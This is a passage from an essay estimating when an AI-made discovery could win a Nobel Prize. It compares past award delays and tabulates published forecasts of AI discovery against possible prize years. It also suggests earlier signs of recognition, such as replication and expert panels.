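AlphaFold2 won the CASP contest in 2020, its developers published the method in 2021, and two of them won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The gap was therefore three or four years, although Times Higher Education puts it at two. None of the usual causes of delay applied. CASP had confirmed the program's accuracy before the paper came out, and scientists could use its predictions almost at once. Predicting protein structures was also a decades-old problem, so nobody had to be persuaded that solving it mattered.

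CRISPR editing took eight years to win a prize, from 2012 to 2020. It was also a tool that other laboratories could try within months. The success of mRNA vaccines in the pandemic led to a prize in 2023, less than three years after the first vaccinations but 18 years after the key discovery in 2005.

An AI scientist would therefore have its best chance of winning an early prize by developing a method that thousands of laboratories could adopt immediately. Work on the diseases that Sam Rodriques considers promising, such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, is much less likely to win one, because treatments need long trials.

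### What this means for the forecasts

The latest year in which an AI can make a discovery and still win by a given date is the date minus the lag:

| Award lag | Discovery needed to win by 2030 | Discovery needed to win by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years, like AlphaFold | 2026 | 2046 |
| 20 years | 2010 | 2030 |
| 30 years, like recent chemistry prizes | 2000 | 2020 |

Even if a prize came as quickly as AlphaFold's did, a 2030 prize would have to be for something that AI has already done. The strongest results of 2026 are in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. ART has no known function, and the new theory of quantum gravity has no test. A prize by 2030 for an AI's own discovery is therefore very unlikely, even if AI makes major advances in the next few years.

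Run forwards from the forecasts, the same sum gives the year in which a prize might follow:

| Forecast of the discovery | Prize after 4 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark: 2027, with people | 2031 | 2047 | 2057 |
| Rodriques: 2030 at the latest | 2034 | 2050 | 2060 |
| Ross King's early date: 2035 | 2039 | 2055 | 2065 |
| Kitano's deadline: 2050 | 2054 | 2070 | 2080 |
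| King's late date: 2075 | 2079 | 2095 | 2105 |

Kitano's 2021 mission included winning the prize by 2050, as well as making a discovery worthy of it. If the prize comes 20 years after the discovery, the discovery would have to be made by 2030, which is Rodriques's date. So if Kitano meant an actual medal, his deadline is about as ambitious as Rodriques's, even though it looks much more cautious.

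The past delays are for discoveries made by people, and AI could shorten or lengthen them. Automated laboratories might confirm results sooner, and committees might hurry to mark a historic event. Committees might also wait longer if they suspected the discovery was partly publicity. Even if a committee moved quickly, a discovery made in March 2030 could not normally win before October 2031, because nominations close at the start of February.

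### The prize as a yardstick

Long delays make the prize good at filtering out mistakes. Critics found the problems with A-Lab's supposedly new materials within months, so a committee that waited 20 years would almost certainly have known about them. But delay does not guarantee accuracy. Johannes Fibiger won the 1926 medicine prize for his claim, published 13 years earlier, that a parasitic worm caused stomach cancer in rats. Later researchers found that he was wrong.

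The prize is much worse at showing what AI has not achieved. It leaves out mathematics and most of biology outside medicine, and there are never enough prizes for all the work that deserves one. If no AI discovery has won by 2040, that will be weak evidence that AI made none in the 2030s. A prize would also not settle whether the AI had worked autonomously. The citation would name people, as it did for AlphaFold, and the list of winners would not show who or what had chosen the question.

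Other signs appear sooner. In the ulcer case, where Robin Warren and Barry Marshall carried out their main study in 1982, the discovery earned recognition in stages:

| Sign | Year | Same delay after a discovery in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Another laboratory gets similar results | By 1984 | 2032 |
| The World Health Organization's cancer agency lists the bacterium as a carcinogen | 1994 | 2042 |
| Marshall wins a Lasker Award, a leading American medical prize | 1995 | 2043 |
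| Warren and Marshall win the Nobel Prize | 2005 | 2053 |

Replication comes first and is the most necessary evidence, but it shows only that a result is correct, and many correct results are minor. Adoption by laboratories with no stake in the discovery is better evidence of importance, especially if it leads to findings they could not have made otherwise. Official decisions, such as drug approvals, come later but require evidence beyond a company's announcement of a breakthrough.

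A panel of specialists could also judge AI discoveries after, say, five years. It could apply Nordén's criteria to a mix of human and AI findings without knowing which were which. A separate group could use the complete logs to decide how much the AI had done alone. If Rodriques's forecast is right, such a panel could confirm it by 2035.
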